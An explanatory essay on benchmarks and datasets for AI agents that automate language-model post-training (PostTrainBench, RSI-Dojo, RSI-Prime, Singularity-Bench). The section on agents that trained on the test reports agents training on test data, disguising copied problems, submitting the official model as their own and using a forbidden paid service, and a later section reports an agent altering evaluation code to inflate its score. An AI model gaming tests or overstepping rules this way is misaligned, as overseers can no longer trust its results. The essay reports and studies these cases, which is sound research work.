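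People chose the base models, the benchmarks and the limits on time and hardware. Those choices keep the test affordable and let agents be compared, but none of them technically required a person. The agents did need a score to aim for, which either a person or a program could have chosen.

### Results since March

Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.8% on version 1.1. That score closes 60% of the gap between the base and official models, while Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap in March.

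Version 1.2 drops function calling, the test on which agents had gained the most. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye et al., 2026) lists the version 1.2 results for Qwen3-4B, one of the base models, as of November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 53.7%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 50.8%.

| Benchmark | Base Qwen3-4B | Trained by Fable 5.1 | Official Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.4% | 93.7% | 86.8% |
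| Programming | 36.6% | 81.1% | 77.4% |
| Health advice | 13.4% | 53.9% | 52.7% |
| School mathematics | 41.9% | 91.0% | 93.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 13.4% | 37.5% | 44.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 3.3% | 25.3% | 53.3% |
| **Weighted average** | **15.5%** | **53.7%** | **61.2%** |

Fable 5.1 closed 83% of the gap for this model. It beat the official version on three of the six tests but remained far behind on competition mathematics. The 83% figure is hard to compare with earlier ones because the tests changed and it covers only one base model.

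Some of the gains may come from distillation, in which an agent downloads a stronger model and trains the base model to imitate it. The rules allow this. Gao and colleagues found that Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, had used distillation for creative writing and health advice, two tests where no simple rule can identify a correct answer. Distillation is a legitimate way to train a small model, but it gives little evidence that an agent could improve on the best models available.

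An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its memory. Opus 5 scored 50.2% with a harness called Locus and 39.9% with Claude Code. This ten-point gap is larger than the differences between most of the leading models, so a low score may be due as much to the harness as to the model.

### Agents that trained on the test

PostTrainBench rewarded agents according to a score, and some found ways to raise it without training a better model. The rules prohibited training on test questions and submitting a different model from the one supplied. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check each run for violations, and any run it flagged received the base model's score.

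In an extended set of runs, the checker found 23 cases of contamination by five agents. Some agents loaded the test questions and trained on them directly. Others copied questions into files of supposedly synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in copied programming problems but kept the instructions, logic and test cases. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model instead of its own.

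In another violation, GPT-5.1 Codex Max generated training data with OpenAI's paid service. Two and a half hours into the run, it had written that this was not allowed, but it used the service after hours of poor results. Rank and colleagues think the rule had by then dropped out of the text the model could still read.

They also suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. This is weak evidence, since Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no violations. Rule-breaking did persist in later models. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided using Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 in its experiments because trial runs with these models either varied too much or involved contamination, such as training on the test data.

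The scores would have been meaningless without the ban on test data. An agent trying to raise its score is a poor judge of whether it has cheated, so something outside the agent had to enforce the ban. A language model did this day to day, but people wrote its rules and revised them as they discovered new forms of cheating.

### Staying with the first plan

Lim and colleagues analysed the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs because an average score doesn't show whether an agent noticed that its approach was failing. They distinguish an agent's strategy (its training algorithm, data source and sequence of training stages) from its execution, which covers everything else, such as the learning rate and data format.

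The distance between an agent's result and the best possible one then has two parts:

total gap = (best possible score − best score with the first strategy) + (best score with the first strategy − actual score)

Suppose the best possible score on a test is 90, the best that supervised fine-tuning could achieve is 75, and the agent gets 70. More tuning could gain at most 5 points. The agent could gain the other 15 only by changing its strategy.

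Agents rarely changed strategy between consecutive training runs, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 pairs (2.1%). Their first choice of strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually retrained all of a model's weights, while Codex usually trained a small set of added weights. Even on competition mathematics, where scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than about 11% of cases.

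An agent that picks a good strategy should keep it, so a low rate of change isn't a fault in itself. To find out whether the agents were missing something, Lim and colleagues ran further experiments with Opus 4.6 on three of the tests. They first gave it a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that examined its models and suggested improvements. These aids raised the share of the gap closed from 49% to 75%. The main agent followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. On the programming test, the second agent repeatedly recommended adding reinforcement learning, and the main agent wrote the code but never ran it.

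More computation didn't change this pattern either. On school mathematics, the agent made about 90% of its progress in the first half of the text it processed. But when the researchers split a run in progress into two copies with the same remaining budget and told one to switch strategy, that copy beat the other on all three tests, by up to 17.44 points. The agent could therefore carry out a different strategy competently once told to.

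This result doesn't show that the instruction has to come from a person. The second agent had already suggested changing strategy, including using reinforcement learning, but the main agent was free to ignore it. A harness that forced the main agent to try a new strategy after several disappointing runs might achieve much of the same gain, although it would sometimes make the agent abandon a good plan too early. The experiments used an older model because the newer ones were unreliable in this setting, so the lock-in may be weaker in late 2026 than in these results.

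### Teaching models to train models

Developers can train models to do better at the parts of the work that agents do poorly. Two projects from November 2026 did this by collecting records of agents at work and training other models to imitate the good records.

Gao and colleagues created RSI-Dojo, a collection of 281 tasks in which an agent has to improve a base model. They had strong models attempt the tasks, then discarded any session in which the agent cheated, made one of several known mistakes or failed to improve the base model. They trained two smaller models on the remaining 324 sessions. The larger one, with 35 billion parameters, improved from 13.1% to 30.0% on PostTrainBench, slightly above GPT-5.5's score in the same setting. It completed a valid training run in 15 of the 28 combinations before this training and in all 28 afterwards.

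Training worked best with both filters. On a shorter version of the benchmark, a model trained on records that passed both scored 53.3%, compared with 30.7% for one trained on records filtered only to remove mistakes and 26.1% for one trained on records filtered only to keep good results. An agent can get a good result despite bad decisions, so a successful record isn't always a good example to imitate.

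Zheng and colleagues took this idea further in RSI-Prime by judging individual decisions. They divided 350 complete records into about 90,000 decisions, such as choosing a dataset or revising a plan. A language model, GLM-5.3, rated the analysis behind each decision, the choice itself and how well the agent carried it out. They excluded messages containing poor decisions from the training targets but kept them in the text, so that the model being trained still had a record of what had gone wrong.

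The researchers trained GLM-5.3 on this data and tested it on version 1.2 of PostTrainBench with Qwen3-4B as the base model. Its score rose from 36.6% to 45.6% after training on the complete records, and to 48.2% when training skipped the decisions rated poor. Some of the training data overlapped with the programming test, but this can't account for much of the improvement, because the programming score rose by 4.3 points and has a weight of 11.5%, which contributed about half a point to a total gain of 11.7. A more serious limitation is that GLM-5.3 also supplied the ratings, so training may have reinforced its existing errors in judging decisions.

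The ratings suggest that the trained model chose its data and training objectives more carefully, but it could have done so without ever reconsidering its first plan. Neither project had a model improve itself. Gao and colleagues state that they used their models to train smaller ones and have not yet used them to train an improved successor.

In both projects, people decided what counted as a bad habit and how much improvement a record had to show. They could have delegated these decisions to the language models that were already applying the criteria. But the training worked only if the criteria were sound, as the difference between the filters shows.

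### Building the reinforcement learning system

Fine-tuning dominates PostTrainBench, so it can't show how well agents design reinforcement learning systems. According to Gao and colleagues, a benchmark by Chen and others called Agent² RL-Bench addresses this directly. It tests whether agents can design, write, debug and run a reinforcement learning pipeline with a fixed workspace and budget. (It is separate from the Agent² system that redesigns environments.)

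*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes a demanding task of this kind. An agent has 12 hours and four GB300 processors to make the language model GLM-4.7-Flash a better coding agent through reinforcement learning. It may not use supervised fine-tuning or distillation, and it has no internet access.

The agent starts with a minimal framework and has to build the system that runs the model's tool-using episodes and trains the model on the resulting rewards. It also chooses the learning algorithm and how to divide the processors between generating episodes and updating the model. That division matters because episodes are long. If too few processors generate episodes, the rest wait for data, and if too many do, the model gets few updates before time runs out.

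The score is the average success rate on two sets of tasks: 73 that the agent can use for checking but not for training, and 100 from SWE-bench Verified that it never sees. Zhou and colleagues compare this score with that of a published recipe for the same model, which they ran with the same 655 training tasks, hardware and time limit.

The other five tasks cover initial training, an intermediate stage that prepares a model for reinforcement learning, the software that serves a model to users, the harness of a coding agent, and the management of a computing cluster. Opus 5.5 with Claude Code matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks. Its overall index was 1.25, about twice the average of 0.60 for the other ten combinations of model and harness.

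This result differs from the one in PostTrainBench, where Opus 5.5 scored 47.8% and the official Qwen3-4B 61.2%, mainly because the agents had to beat different baselines. The official models in PostTrainBench had far more computation than the agents, while the human-built systems in Singularity-Bench had the same hardware and, in the training tasks, the same number of hours.

The second comparison is fairer to the agent, but it may favour the agent too much. Zhou and colleagues took the reinforcement learning recipe from a machine with eight processors of another type and adapted it to the test. For initial training, they tried two published configurations and kept the better one. The agents could spend their entire budget looking for whatever worked best under these exact limits. A human team given the same 12 hours to optimise its system might have done better than the published recipe.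 The result therefore shows that one agent can replace a good standard solution, but not that it can outperform the engineers who wrote it.

The reinforcement learning task also covers only half of the third degree. The agent designed most of the learner, but people supplied nearly all of the problem: the training tasks, the sandbox where commands run, the program that passes them on and the graders that calculate the reward. ARPG covers the other half. Agent² designed parts of both the learner and the problem, but only for environments that already worked.

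Nothing technical prevents a test from combining the two jobs. An agent could receive a sentence such as "make this model better at repairing software" and have to write the training tasks and graders as well as the learner. People would still need to keep a hidden test, since otherwise the agent could write easy tasks and report success. Zhou and colleagues had good reason to keep the tasks and graders constant, because if these had varied, they couldn't have told whether a high score came from a better learner or an easier problem.

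### Who chooses the problem

In all of these experiments, people decided what the trained model should be good at, so the results can't show that the agents would choose badly. But there is some evidence about smaller parts of choosing a problem.

Part of designing a learning agent is finding tasks worth training it on. The program that built RSI-Dojo searched papers from seven conferences over three years, along with an existing collection of tests. A language-model agent judged whether each candidate offered usable data and kept 547. Agents then tried to reconstruct the evaluations and produced 315 working tasks. The program removed tasks with unreliable scores and tasks on which a stronger model didn't outscore a weak one by at least 10 percentage points, leaving 281.

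This automates a lot of work, including some that companies pay experts to do. The program did little to determine which problems matter, because researchers had already decided that when they wrote the papers, and Gao and colleagues set the thresholds. The difficulty test also selects for problems that current models can learn and a program can score. The collection would miss any worthwhile problem that nobody had turned into a dataset.

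Another part is deciding how to measure progress. In the intermediate-stage task of Singularity-Bench, the agent selects training data for a model that will later go through a fixed period of reinforcement learning. It doesn't know which tests will produce the final score, so it must design its own experiments and evaluations to compare data mixtures. Each experiment takes time from the main training run. Opus 5.5 at least matched the human recipe on this task, which suggests that an agent can devise a useful interim measure of success when someone else has set the final one.

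Letting the agent set the final measure as well would be a much bigger step. In early trials of PostTrainBench, a Codex agent altered the evaluation software to inflate its score. Rank and colleagues could recognise this as cheating because they had defined success independently. If the agent had defined success itself, it would have been allowed to change the evaluation.

An independent standard doesn't always require a person at the time of the test. A sensor at the corridor's door can count parcels, and a hidden set of software bugs can test a coding agent. But a better training pipeline wouldn't show whether the building's occupants care more about speed or safety. A machine could ask them or infer the answer from their behaviour.
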